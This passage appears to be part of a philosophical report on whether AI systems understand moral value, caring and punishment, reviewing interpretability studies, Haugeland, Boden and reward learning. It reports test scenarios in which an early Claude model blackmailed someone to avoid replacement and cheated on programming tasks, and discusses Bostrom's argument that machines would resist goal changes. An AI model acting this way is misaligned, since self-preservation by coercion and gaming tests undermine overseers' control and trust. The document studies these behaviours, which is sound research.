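A model can track moral value very accurately and still misapply it to other judgments, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very good to very bad, and made versions with more and more grammatical errors. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but a small Qwen model's had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a correct sentence about using retirement savings to pay for clean water at 9.29, and that of an equally correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77.

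The researchers also added objects with known prices, such as a cheap or an expensive watch, to the background of the same actions. The Qwen model's price ratings correlated at 0.73 with how good the actions were, and at no more than 0.30 with the real prices. More capable commercial models did not significantly confuse morality with grammar, but several confused it with price. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral direction in the Qwen model's activity, its price ratings became more accurate, which suggests that moral information had been interfering with them.

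The models' moral ratings, by contrast, were excellent. The Qwen model's ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, and neither grammar nor price affected them much. These models track moral value well, but some do not understand where it applies. Someone who understands what makes an act wrong also knows that the act's wrongness has no bearing on the grammar of a sentence about it. A factory machine with the same fault might value a reliable part less because the person who delivered it had been unkind. This failure of understanding is limited to particular models, since others in the same study largely avoided the mistake about grammar.

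### From abstract values to particular cases

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, came closest to testing understanding, because they asked whether a model's abstract knowledge of a value carries over to particular events. In six models, they trained probes only on general discussions of ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity, and then applied the probes to stories. In one story, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, and the word "curiosity" never appears. In all six models, the probe for a value responded more strongly to stories about that value than to other stories. The same was true of the reasoning that models wrote when choosing between two actions.

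Zhang and colleagues then pushed the models' activity along these directions. This changed whether a model judged that an event involved the value and which of two actions it chose, but not its judgments about general descriptions of the value. The researchers suggest that abstract values may work as stable anchors. They also say the push may have had little room to change the answers about general descriptions, because the models were already almost certain of them. For the particular events, the researchers had removed the cases in which the models were very certain.

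The probes found values in stories that did not name them, so they were tracking more than a word. This is evidence for one part of understanding, the ability to apply a concept to new cases. But a story about children and a hidden diary resembles general talk about curiosity in many ways, and a model could detect the resemblance without understanding why someone would value curiosity. Language models also produced much of the material. GPT-4o wrote the general sentences about each value and scored how relevant each word was, so the probes may partly have learned how one language model writes about values.

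Kirchin's chocolate example would make a harder test, because the same refusal changes from cruel to kind and back as the reader learns more, while the subject of the story hardly changes. Researchers could write many such stories about acts that no one has discussed before, and check whether the model changes its judgment at the right points and can say which fact made the difference. They could also ask the model what the child would feel and what the adult could do to put things right. A model that did all this reliably would understand cruelty in the sense used here, even if its own choices never depended on whether an act was cruel.

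## Whether a machine that cares about nothing could understand caring

A machine might learn from human text what people find wrong with cruelty without itself blaming anyone for it. It would have to know what people care about, since leaving a child out of a party is cruel only if the child minds. Some philosophers think a machine that cares about nothing could not learn this, because it could not understand what it is for something to matter to someone.

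### Wanting and caring

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), distinguishes caring about something from merely wanting it. Someone may want to flick a crumb off the table and be willing to do it, yet not mind if the desire disappeared before she moved. If she cared about something, she would want to go on wanting it. She would see neglecting the desire as a lapse, and would try to revive it if it faded. Caring is therefore a commitment to a desire over time. Even a very strong desire can lack this commitment, as when a smoker badly craves a cigarette but wishes only to be rid of the craving.

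Caring also gives people something to lose. Frankfurt, in *The importance of what we care about* (1982), describes a person who cares about something as invested in it, losing when it does badly and gaining when it does well. May (2024), in *Care and vulnerability*, similarly says that what we care about matters to us and that we feel a sense of loss when it is threatened. He then considers whether anyone could care without that feeling. A doctor who worked for years to keep a patient alive but felt nothing when the patient died would be a hard case. Such cases matter for machines because engineers could probably give a machine a lasting commitment more easily than grief.

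Suppose the owners of the factory replace the machine's count of finished units with a count of clean windows, and it starts cleaning windows just as energetically. Then it never cared about units and was only raising a number. A machine that plans further ahead might try to stop its owners from changing its goal. As Bostrom argued, it would have a reason to, because with a new goal it would make fewer units. This is close to wanting to keep wanting something. But the machine may still have nothing to lose. After a bad week the count is lower, but it isn't obvious that this is bad *for the machine* in the way that a child's illness is bad for the child's father.

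Frankfurt would probably set a higher standard than this. He thinks caring depends on being able to step back from one's desires and approve or disapprove of them, which he believes small children and other animals cannot do. If he is right, a toddler who brings a blanket to a crying parent doesn't care about the parent, which is hard to believe. Commitment and vulnerability seem closer to what people ordinarily mean by caring, and are easier to look for in a machine.

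Frankfurt's account also suggests what a machine would have to know to understand caring. Someone who cares about her dog will not be content with an equally good replacement. She will wonder how the dog is even when nothing reminds her of it, and anyone who threatens it can put pressure on her. If the dog were dying, she would probably refuse a pill that made her stop minding. A machine could be right about all of this without caring about any dog. The philosopher John Haugeland argued, however, that a machine that cared about nothing could not understand even a short story about a pet.

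### The rat and the snake

*Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) sets out the argument, which Haugeland published in 1979. Haugeland was interested in how much a text requires of its reader. To make sense of a chess move, a reader needs the rules and the earlier moves. To know what was wet in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", a reader needs common sense about raincoats and bathtubs. In a detective story, a reader must keep several versions of events in mind, because a harmless remark may turn out to be a clue. Haugeland thought that some stories also require a reader who has something at stake in her own life.

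Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on Haugeland's argument, retells his examples. In one, a woman was walking her pet rat around a campus when a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", which suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating that the woman was embarrassed. He thought only a being with a sense of self that matters to it, and that events can damage, could appreciate this. In his view, computers have no such sense of self, or, as he put it, they "don't give a damn".

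In another of his examples, a fable by Aesop, a snake kills a farmer's son, the farmer cuts off its tail, and the snake takes revenge on his animals. The farmer then brings the snake sweets and proposes that they be friends, since they are now even. The snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his son and it will never forget its tail. To follow the story, a reader has to know that no revenge can make up for a child's death. A machine that merely kept count might, like the farmer, treat the losses as cancelling out.

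According to Lancaster University's notes, Haugeland liked language as a test of machine intelligence because it is so clear. After reading a text, a machine either can or can't answer the questions that a competent person could. By this standard, the evidence is now against him. Lemelin reports that ChatGPT correctly explains the sentence about the raincoat, and that researchers who used to run the Winograd Schema Challenge, a well-known test made up of similar puzzles, accept that language models have overcome it. Current models can also explain why the woman was embarrassed and why the farmer's offer was foolish. So either these models have something at stake, or a reader can answer such questions without having anything at stake.

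### Understanding as a way of living

Lemelin accepts nearly all of this but still thinks Haugeland was right. He distinguishes two views of what caring adds to understanding, adapting terms from the philosopher Matthew Boyle. On an *additive* view, people and language models process text in much the same way, and people have caring as an extra. On a *transformative* view, which Lemelin attributes to Haugeland, caring changes the ability itself, so a model that gives the same answers as a person is doing something different in kind. Lemelin denies that understanding is something people and models both do in different ways, as flying is for birds and aeroplanes.

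Lemelin's reasons come from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who used "care" for the basic structure of human life. People find themselves with a past they did not choose, are absorbed in present routines, and are always heading towards some idea of who they might become. Lemelin thinks that things make sense to people only within a life of this kind, and only because such a life can go wrong. His example is a biologist who studies how cells divide. Getting the details right matters to her because of who she is trying to be. If her results do not fit the theory on which she built her career, she may have to give up that theory, and perhaps her idea of herself.

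Haugeland made a similar argument when Pagondiotis interviewed him for *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006). He said that nobody could be a scientist without minding when theory and observation conflict. He also thought that people can refuse to follow a rule because of love, faith or conscience, whereas a computer cannot refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. He called the suggestion that conscience might itself be a program with very high priority absurd and even vile, but that reply gives little reason to reject it.

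The success of language models doesn't refute the transformative view, because the view no longer predicts that they will get anything wrong. For the same reason, it gives no ground for denying that a machine can understand caring in the sense used here, which concerns what the machine can infer, explain and predict. Lemelin, like Searle, describes a further kind of understanding that perfect answers cannot establish. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) instead looks for structures inside a model that are sophisticated and specific enough to compare with human understanding. Lemelin would presumably not accept such structures as enough, since no structure by itself gives a model a life that can go badly.

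The part about responsibility is easier to test. If a machine that didn't mind being wrong tended to cling to failed theories, we could see this in its work. But such a machine could abandon a failed theory because its training had rewarded accurate predictions, just as an auditor corrects the accounts of a company she doesn't care about. Haugeland could reply that a good auditor cares about auditing, if not about the company. That may be true, but he would still have to show that only caring could produce the same corrections.

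### Understanding embarrassment without a self

Two replies to Haugeland appeared long before language models. The later one, *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990), responds to his 1985 book, in which he predicted that no system would understand talk about people unless it shared their "ego involvement", meaning roughly that how things go for them matters to them. The paper objects that Haugeland had not shown that a system must simulate the processes behind ego involvement to understand it, and that even if it must, a system can simulate ego involvement without having it.

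Both objections are plausible. People often work out how someone else feels by simulating it, imagining themselves in the same position, but they have other methods. A marriage counsellor may learn from hundreds of couples that a certain joke humiliates husbands, though it would never have bothered her. The prisoners with psychopathy in the previous section, who could tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, may also have relied on something other than fellow feeling. The second objection resembles Searle's remark that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Searle was arguing that a machine can simulate understanding without understanding anything. Here the same point supports the view that a machine could understand caring without caring, because forecasters learn a great deal about rain from simulations in which nothing gets wet.

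Edelson (1986), in *Can a System Be Intelligent if It Never Gives a Damn?*, had already suggested a slightly different arrangement, in which a system that needs no emotional faculties of its own could contain another that has them. He called this a relief, since we might prefer the outer system not to have them. The factory machine, for example, could predict how an embarrassed worker will behave by running a model of her. If the inner system really has emotions, this concedes more to Haugeland than the 1990 reply does, because the machine understands embarrassment only through something inside it that can be embarrassed. If the inner system only simulates emotions, the arrangement is an example of what the 1990 reply describes.

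None of these authors claimed to have built such a system. Their replies show a gap in Haugeland's argument, since he described how people understand embarrassment and concluded that anything must understand it the same way. To fill the gap, he would need a reason to think that no other method could work, and the success of language models makes such a reason harder to find.

### Needs, goals and indifference

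The philosopher Margaret Boden argued in *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018* that people's caring is based on their needs, which are much the same for everyone. These include bodily needs and psychological ones, such as the needs for belonging and esteem identified by Abraham Maslow. People's goals differ widely, but they accept a goal only in relation to their needs. Computers have no needs, so in her view they have no real goals and cannot care. She concluded that people and AI systems cannot truly collaborate, and that working alongside machines will not do for people what ordinary employment does.

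*Robot says: Whatever*, an essay adapted from the lecture, begins with a novella by Henry James. John Marcher believes that something sets him apart from everyone else, but he cannot work out what it is. At the end he learns that nobody has ever really mattered to him, not even the friend he has treated considerately for years. Boden compares him to AI systems, "for which nothing matters". The comparison fits in one respect, because Marcher is helpful and dutiful without caring. But he is a man with ordinary needs, so needs are not enough for caring. He also takes most of his life to see what he lacks, long after his friend has seen it. If real people were like this, it would give Haugeland some support, but a fictional character is not evidence.

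Boden's argument depends on what counts as a need. The factory machine needs electricity and a car needs oil, but she could answer that these are needs only relative to what people want from the machine. Running out of oil is bad for a car's driver, not for the car, whereas starving is bad for a person whatever anyone else wants. This distinction is sensible and fits Frankfurt's idea that someone who cares has something to lose. But some things people care about are hard to trace to their own needs, as when a woman spends her last months recording a dying language that nobody will speak after her. Boden could say that this meets a need for meaning, but if every goal counts as meeting some need, the claim that goals depend on needs has little content.

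The blog Conscious Entities agrees with Boden that no current computer has anything quite like human motivation, but argues that her lecture doesn't convincingly explain why computers could never have it. She seems to rely mostly on social life, and the blog objects that someone who grew up alone would still have motives, and that machines might interact with people or with one another. One commenter argues that a robot vacuum cleaner that seeks out a socket when its battery runs low already has something like hunger. Another replies that the robot is an elaborate set of switches, and that it "wants" the socket only as a rolling stone "wants" the bottom of the hill. The psychiatrist David Silbersweig, whom the Michael Dukakis Institute quotes in *Robots won't take over the world because of their lack of emotions*, also thinks that "never" goes too far. He suggests that a complex system might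 develop some meaningful form of subjectivity, although he doesn't know how anyone would verify it.

Boden's argument supports the claim that a machine's goals do not come from any good of its own. But even if computers have no needs at all, it does not show that they lack the concept of caring. A vet understands why a sow needs straw to build a nest, although she has never needed to build one herself. Nor does the argument show that machines lack motives in the sense that matters for predicting them. A chess program selects moves because they tend to win, and its opponent can use this to predict its play whether or not winning is a real goal for the program. Boden also thought that machines lack feeling, and wrote that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling" (quoted in her 2025 *New York Times* obituary). That may well be true, but the absence of needs supports it only if feelings depend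 on needs.

Boden also found her view reassuring. Asked whether robots would take over society, she answered that they "certainly won't want to". Conscious Entities objects that a machine could do dangerous things without wanting anything in the full human sense. For example, a self-driving car with the goal of avoiding collisions might force every other vehicle off the road. A commenter recalls the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether machines can think is like asking whether submarines can swim, and adds that a submarine can still sink your boat.

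The critics are right about this. Bostrom's reasons for expecting machines to protect themselves and their goals depend on how machines choose actions, and would apply equally to a machine that felt nothing. *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* (2026), a philosopher's post that starts from Haugeland's remark, even treats indifference as part of the danger. It discusses Bostrom's imaginary machine that makes as many paperclips as possible, and attributes the disaster to the machine's inability to ask whether paperclips are worth making. Boden is still partly right, because a machine with no lasting commitment to any goal would have no reason to resist a change of goal, and would be safer in that respect than one that guarded its goals. But engineers would have to check for this kind of indifference, and could not infer it from the machine's lack of needs or feelings.

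Giving machines the ability to care would not obviously make them safer either. The same post reports Blake Elias's worry that such machines might not care about people, or about the things people care about. At present, a company can tell a machine what to work on, but a machine with cares of its own might pursue something else.

### Proposals for machines that care

Several researchers have proposed giving machines what Haugeland and Boden thought they lacked. In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio suggested building robots that have to maintain themselves, as living things do. Living things keep their temperature, energy and chemistry within limits they can survive, a process called homeostasis. The robots would have soft bodies that could be damaged, and many sensors to detect the damage. Their neural networks would learn to connect what the robots saw and heard with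 the condition of their bodies. Man and Damasio hoped that this would make robots more adaptable, and that it might eventually lead to something like feelings.

In a simple version of such a machine, each bodily quantity has a preferred level, and the machine earns a reward for getting closer to it. If the preferred battery charge is 80 per cent, going from 40 to 60 per cent cuts the distance from 40 points to 20 and earns a reward of 20, while going from 80 to 90 loses 10. Unlike the factory machine, which gains from every extra unit, this machine can have enough. That makes the preferred level more like a need, but the arithmetic alone cannot make it one. The factory's owners could reward their machine in the same way for making exactly 500 units a week, and it still wouldn't need 500 units. The robot differs because it will stop working if it fails to maintain its levels, so it has something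 to lose, if a machine can have anything to lose.

This directly answers Boden's claim that computers have no needs. It might also help a machine understand hunger or injury, which text seems to convey less well than pleasantness, judging by Xu and colleagues' results. It would help less with embarrassment, which involves other people's opinions, and it wouldn't lead the machine to care about anyone else. A machine with a strong drive to preserve itself might also be harder to switch off. Man and Damasio recognized that looking after oneself is not enough, and suggested that feeling machines should also have empathy. The machine's consideration for others would then depend on empathy, which a vulnerable body doesn't guarantee.

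In 2022 Thomas Doctor, Michael Levin and three colleagues drew on biology and Buddhist thought to propose, more broadly, that care drives intelligence. In their account, an agent is under stress when its situation differs from the one it is trying to reach, and caring is concern for reducing such stress. They measured an agent by its "cognitive light cone", which is how far its goals extend in space and time. A bacterium deals with the sugar around it over the next few minutes, while a person may work for people on other continents or for generations not yet born. They recommended designing AI around the Buddhist vow to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient beings, because an agent that took on everyone's stress would always have more to learn.

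If this definition is right, machines that pursue goals already care a little, and Boden is wrong almost by definition. But the definition leaves out much of what Frankfurt meant. A machine that counted every grain of sand in the galaxy would have a far-reaching goal and no concern for anyone. The claim that care drives intelligence is more plausible for an agent that tries to help everyone, because it must be ready for a huge range of goals. The theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that competence across many goals requires a detailed world model. But that requirement comes from the variety of the goals, not the motive for pursuing them, so a delivery company that served the whole world for money would have to know just as much about its customers as one that loved them.

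Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made the best-known proposal at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said that people would not be able to keep machines much cleverer than themselves submissive, and that the only example he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one was a mother controlled by her baby. He therefore suggested giving AI systems something like maternal instincts. He expected that most machines with such instincts would not want to remove them, because they would not want people to die. This is a form of Frankfurt's commitment, since the machine would want to go on caring. Hinton admitted that he did not know how to build such instincts into a machine.

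The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with him at the same conference, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection points to a weakness in the comparison. A baby can make its mother get up at three in the morning, but she still decides what it eats, where it lives and when it sleeps. Mothers also expect their children to grow up and run their own lives, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be if machines stayed cleverer than people for ever. Wanting someone to survive also doesn't settle what is good for them. A machine that loved the woman at station seven might keep her out of the factory to protect her wrist, even though she cares about keeping her job. A maternal machine would therefore have to understand what people care about as well as be committed to them. Hinton's proposal concerns the commitment, and neither he nor anyone else has shown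 how to produce it.

### Emotion concepts in a language model

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have looked for something more modest, the concepts of emotions inside a language model. In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues reported a study of the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They chose 171 words for emotions and had the model write stories of about a paragraph in which a character feels one of them. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 stories in total.

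They then recorded the model's internal activity on each story, starting at the fiftieth word or word fragment, by which point the emotion should have been clear. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main patterns from emotionally neutral text. This left a direction in the model's activity, or *vector*, for each emotion.

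The vectors responded to the right emotions in other documents, and they responded to meaning even when the text contained no emotional words. Researchers varied only the dose in a user's message about taking Tylenol for back pain. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. Merely matching words with feelings would not produce this change, because little but a number differed between the messages, so the model had to connect the number with danger and danger with fear.

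To test whether the vectors were related to the model's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the two in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The more strongly an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher it tended to score, with a correlation of 0.71. For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −0.74.

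The researchers then added vectors to the model's internal activity while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, this means that if two activities had been equally popular, the model would now choose the "blissful" one over the unaltered one about 77 per cent of the time, and the "hostile" one about 15 per cent. Across the 35 vectors they tried, those that had correlated most strongly with preference also tended to change it most. This is good evidence that the vectors affect what the model chooses, but it is less clear how. Adding "blissful" may have made the model more inclined towards an activity, or it may have changed what the model took the activity to be like.

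The "loving" vector is the closest of these to caring. The researchers wrote 12 user messages, each meant to suggest a different emotion, and measured the vectors just before the model began its reply. "Loving" was active for all 12, including messages from someone whose dog had died, someone whose colleague had stolen credit for their work and someone happily watching the rain. Sofroniew and colleagues consider this consistent with a tendency to give empathetic replies. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds a case in which the vector is active before and during the model's sympathetic answer to a user who writes that everything is terrible. The evidence is suggestive but thin. Nearly all the messages confided something personal, so the vector may partly have reflected what the users had written.

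Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions", and stress that they do not imply that the model feels anything. The study therefore has no bearing on Boden's claim that a computer's goals are empty of feeling, but it does bear on whether such goals can do harm even if the model feels nothing. The researchers gave an early version of the model test scenarios in which it could avoid being replaced by blackmailing someone. It resorted to blackmail 22 per cent of the time, and more often when they added the "desperate" vector. Adding the same vector also made the model cheat more on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, sometimes without any sign of desperation in what it wrote.

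The results also count against Haugeland's original argument. According to Anthropic, the vectors come mostly from pretraining, in which the model only predicts text. So without the life that Haugeland thought necessary, the model acquired concepts of emotion that it connects with dangers, losses and choices. He could reply that the model does have something at stake, but he would have to drop his claim that computers don't give a damn. The results don't count against Lemelin's version, because he already allows that models may do everything a person does with a text.

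The study fits the replies to Haugeland better. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character the author is writing, much like Edelson's system within a system. When the model writes a story, the vectors track the character's emotions, and afterwards they may return to tracking the assistant's. The model uses the same concept of sadness for a widow in a story, a user in distress and its own side of the conversation. Using one concept for different people and situations is part of having that concept, whether or not anyone involved is sad.

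The vectors provide much less evidence of caring in Frankfurt's sense. They mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, and the researchers found no lasting activity that would amount to an emotional state of the assistant. The model can draw on its earlier activity within a conversation, so it could keep track of such a state in another way. But someone who cares about a friend notices when her concern is fading and does something about it, and the experiments did not look for anything like this. If a "loving" vector were active while a grieving user described his dog, but inactive as soon as he asked for help with a spreadsheet, the model could reply very kindly without any lasting interest in how he was.

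## What a machine would need in order to understand punishment

A machine could know exactly what people care about and still not know what a punishment is. Caring involves a person and whatever she cares about, while punishment also involves a rule, someone who broke it and someone with the standing to respond. If a factory's owners cut the machine's computing power after a bad week, the machine would plan more slowly whatever their reason. To understand the cut as a punishment, it would have to know why they made it.

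### The parts of the concept

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known analysis of punishment in *Prolegomenon to the Principles of Punishment* (1959). In the standard case, an actual or supposed offender undergoes pain, or something else normally considered unpleasant, for an offence against the rules of a legal system. People other than the offender impose it intentionally, with that system's authority. Hart counted punishments in families and schools as secondary cases, and punishments in a factory would be secondary too.

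Joel Feinberg argued in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) that definitions of this kind leave out condemnation. A parking ticket and a free kick for offside are penalties, but a prison sentence for robbery also expresses resentment and disapproval. A driver can decide that parking near the hospital is worth the ticket without misunderstanding parking tickets, but a robber who thinks of prison as only a penalty has missed the condemnation.

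Each part presupposes other concepts, and the machine would need them to make sense of the cut in its computing power:

| Part of punishment | Concept it presupposes | What the machine would have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Something unpleasant | Harm to a subject | Whether the cut is bad for anyone, and for whom |
| For an offence | A rule | Whether low output broke a rule or was only unwelcome |
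| Imposed on the offender | Responsibility | Whether the bad week was its own doing |
| Intentionally, by an authority | Other people's aims and rights | Whether the owners made the cut, and were entitled to |
| Expressing condemnation | Blame | Whether the owners disapproved of what it did |

These concepts have to work together. Suppose the machine learns that output fell because a supplier's lorry crashed. If it understands punishment, it should conclude that the owners have no good reason to punish it. A machine that had only noticed that its power drops after bad weeks would still expect the drop.

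A language model can learn these connections from human text, but a machine trained only by reward has only its rewards to learn from. Engineers sometimes call a negative reward a punishment.

### Why a negative reward is not a punishment

Suppose the factory machine receives a reward of −10 whenever it stacks crates in front of a fire exit and 10 whenever it stacks them elsewhere. At first it does each about half the time, so its average reward is about 0. A common kind of training algorithm compares each reward with the average. The reward for blocking the exit is about 10 below average, so the algorithm adjusts the network to make blocking it less likely. After enough repetitions, the machine leaves the exit clear.

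This procedure does not require the network to represent the penalty. In many systems, only the training algorithm receives the reward, while the network receives inputs such as camera images. The finished machine might have no variable for the penalty or even for fire exits, just a tendency to put crates elsewhere. That tendency remains if the developers then stop the training and switch off the rewards.

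The minus sign has no special significance either. If the developers add 10 to both rewards, the machine gets 0 for blocking the exit and 20 for leaving it clear. The average is now 10, so blocking the exit still earns 10 less than average, and the algorithm makes the same adjustment. This assumes that every training run has the same number of steps, because otherwise the extra points could favor longer runs. Both versions produce the same machine, although few people would call a reward of 0 a punishment.

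The connection with a rule is also missing. The developers may have had a fire regulation in mind, but the algorithm would make the same changes if the −10 came from a broken sensor, so the offence appears only in the developers' description of the training.

But people also learn norms partly by reinforcement. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes experiments in which adults rated faces or pieces of music and then learned whether other people agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. So learning by reinforcement does not in itself prevent a machine from understanding punishment. A child may stop drawing on the walls after a scolding and only later understand what the scolding was for. The reward procedure does not guarantee that later understanding.

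Training a language model by reward changes a network that already has concepts of good and bad. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) cites work by Han and colleagues, who gave a model a neutral task and compared its internal activity when it was earning rewards and when it was earning penalties. The difference lined up with the model's concepts of positive and negative emotions. So although a network need not represent a negative reward as something bad, a language model may do so.

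### Penalties in training and penalties in words

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) compared training a model with a penalty and only telling it about one. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than saying "I don't know" only if *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent sure, and with a penalty of 100, more than 99 per cent sure.

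The researchers gave 11 leading models of the time questions in mathematics, medicine and science, and told them that a wrong answer would carry a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically declined to answer less than 1 per cent of the questions, and their error rates barely changed as the penalty rose. When the penalty is 100, a model that gets one question in ten wrong loses an average of 9.1 points per question, whereas it would score 0 if it declined them all.

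Training with the penalty had a much larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Without a penalty, about 15 per cent of its answers were wrong. With penalties between 1 and 5, fewer than 2 per cent were wrong, and the model declined most of the hard puzzles but few of the easy ones. With a penalty of 10, it went through a phase of declining 97 per cent of the easy puzzles before it recovered and answered most of them. Declining is a quick way to avoid penalties, and learning which puzzles are safe to answer takes longer, which is a simpler explanation than fear followed by returning confidence.

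The models that could read about the penalty mostly ignored it. The model whose behaviour changed did not need to represent the penalty, because it trained with only one. Feinberg would also call this a penalty rather than a punishment, since nobody condemns a model for getting a puzzle wrong.

Other studies of incentives in prompts have had similar results. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), the threat of losing money raised a small Mistral model's rating of its own motivation from about 81 to 89. Its answers became slightly longer, but its performance did not change significantly. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) concludes that incentives stated in a prompt have little effect unless they are also built into the payoffs of the task.

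Consequences described in words can still matter when they concern harm in the world. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared work that models produced for an ordinary competition with work whose success would lead to something harmful. The work with harmful consequences won only 40.5 per cent of the comparisons, so the models seem to have done slightly worse when success would cause harm. This shows some sensitivity to harm, which is one part of understanding punishment, but the harm was not a response to anything the models had done.

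### Deterrence and desert

A machine that plans ahead can represent a penalty before it happens. Suppose that running a press without its safety guard produces 40 extra units a week. An inspector visits one week in ten, and the fine for a missing guard equals the value of 300 units. The expected fine is 30 units a week, so a machine that only maximizes output removes the guard. If the fine rises to 500 units, the expected fine is 50, and the machine puts the guard back.

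This machine has more than a trained habit, because it can change its plan as soon as it is told about the new fine. It represents what it might do, how likely the fine is and how much it would lose. But its calculation doesn't distinguish a fine from a breakdown or a fee. It would make the same calculation if running without the guard had a one in ten chance of causing a breakdown that cost 500 units, or if the government sold permits to do it for 50 units a week.

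Deterrence, or preventing offences by threatening a penalty, requires only that a machine expect the penalty and act to avoid it. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) suggests that agents with no objection of their own to breaking a norm might learn to expect punishment and comply for that reason. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes following a norm out of fear of punishment from sincerely endorsing it. A machine that keeps a safety guard on only to avoid a fine will remove it once inspections stop.

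As with the tired and angry crews, the machine needs to make finer distinctions when it has more options. It might be able to hide the fact that the guard is missing, blame the night shift, apologise or appeal. It would then need different plans for fines and breakdowns, because an apology may reduce a fine but won't repair a bearing. To choose well, it has to know what the inspector believes and which excuses people accept.

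Desert is the idea that someone ought to receive a penalty because of what he did. Suppose someone removes the guard from a press, a worker loses a finger, and the managers sack a man who was on holiday that week. If most workers believe he removed the guard, sacking him deters them just as well as sacking the person who did it. A machine that models punishment only as deterrence would find nothing wrong with this, and would fail to predict how angry the man's friends will be, since they know he was away. To predict their anger, it needs to represent who did what, whether they meant to, and what people think is a fair response.

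A machine that manages people therefore has a practical reason to understand what people deserve, but it could treat this purely as a fact about what they resent. It might predict perfectly which dismissals the workers will accept and still have no objection of its own to sacking an innocent man. By the standard used here, that machine would understand punishment without valuing justice.

### Agents that learn to punish

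Machines can also learn to punish. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied groups of eight agents that learned from reward alone, without human data. The agents moved around a grid and ate berries worth 4 points each. One colour of berry was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent started to get only 1 point per berry. This delay made it hard to learn which berry had caused the drop. Each agent could also fire a beam at another, which took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target.

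In some groups the poisonous berry was taboo. When an agent ate one, the other agents saw it change colour, but it could not see the change itself. Any agent that then hit it with the beam gained 15 points overall instead of losing 20. In other groups, a harmless berry was also taboo. The researchers call this extra taboo a "silly rule".

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one, they first learned not to shoot unmarked agents, then got better at shooting marked ones, and then learned to leave the taboo berries alone. Groups that also had the silly rule learned to avoid the poison faster and, for part of the training, earned more in total. The researchers think this is because this second taboo gave the agents more practice at punishing.

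From the outside, this has several of Hart's elements. An agent that does something forbidden suffers a loss, and another agent imposes it. But Köster and colleagues note that the agents began without any concept of a norm or a punishment, and that the researchers supplied both the taboos and the reward for enforcing them. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, says that the design does not assume the agents understand what a rule is. An agent could shoot marked agents only because each hit earns 15 points. It would have the same reason to shoot if agents were marked at random, so its behaviour is no evidence that it connects the mark with an offence.

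The agents that obeyed the taboos may not have represented punishment either. The researchers placed trained agents alone in a small room with one berry. Agents from groups with the silly rule avoided even the harmless taboo berry, although nobody was there to punish them. An agent that knew it was alone and weighed the likely penalty would have eaten the berry. It is simpler to suppose that training had made the agents avoid the colour than that they expected someone to turn up.

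Condemnation is also missing from Köster and colleagues' experiment. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* discusses the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's distinction between complying with norms, enforcing them and commenting on them. If learning to conform were enough, even fruit flies might count as following norms, since females copy one another's preferences for males of a certain colour. Commenting adds approval or disapproval, and some comments also appeal to a standard, as "Your behavior is inappropriate" does, whereas "I do not like your behavior" only reports an attitude. Köster and colleagues suggest that their beam could stand for a message, such as a raised eyebrow that makes someone feel ashamed, but in the experiment it conveys only a loss of 35 points.

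### Language models that punish unfairness

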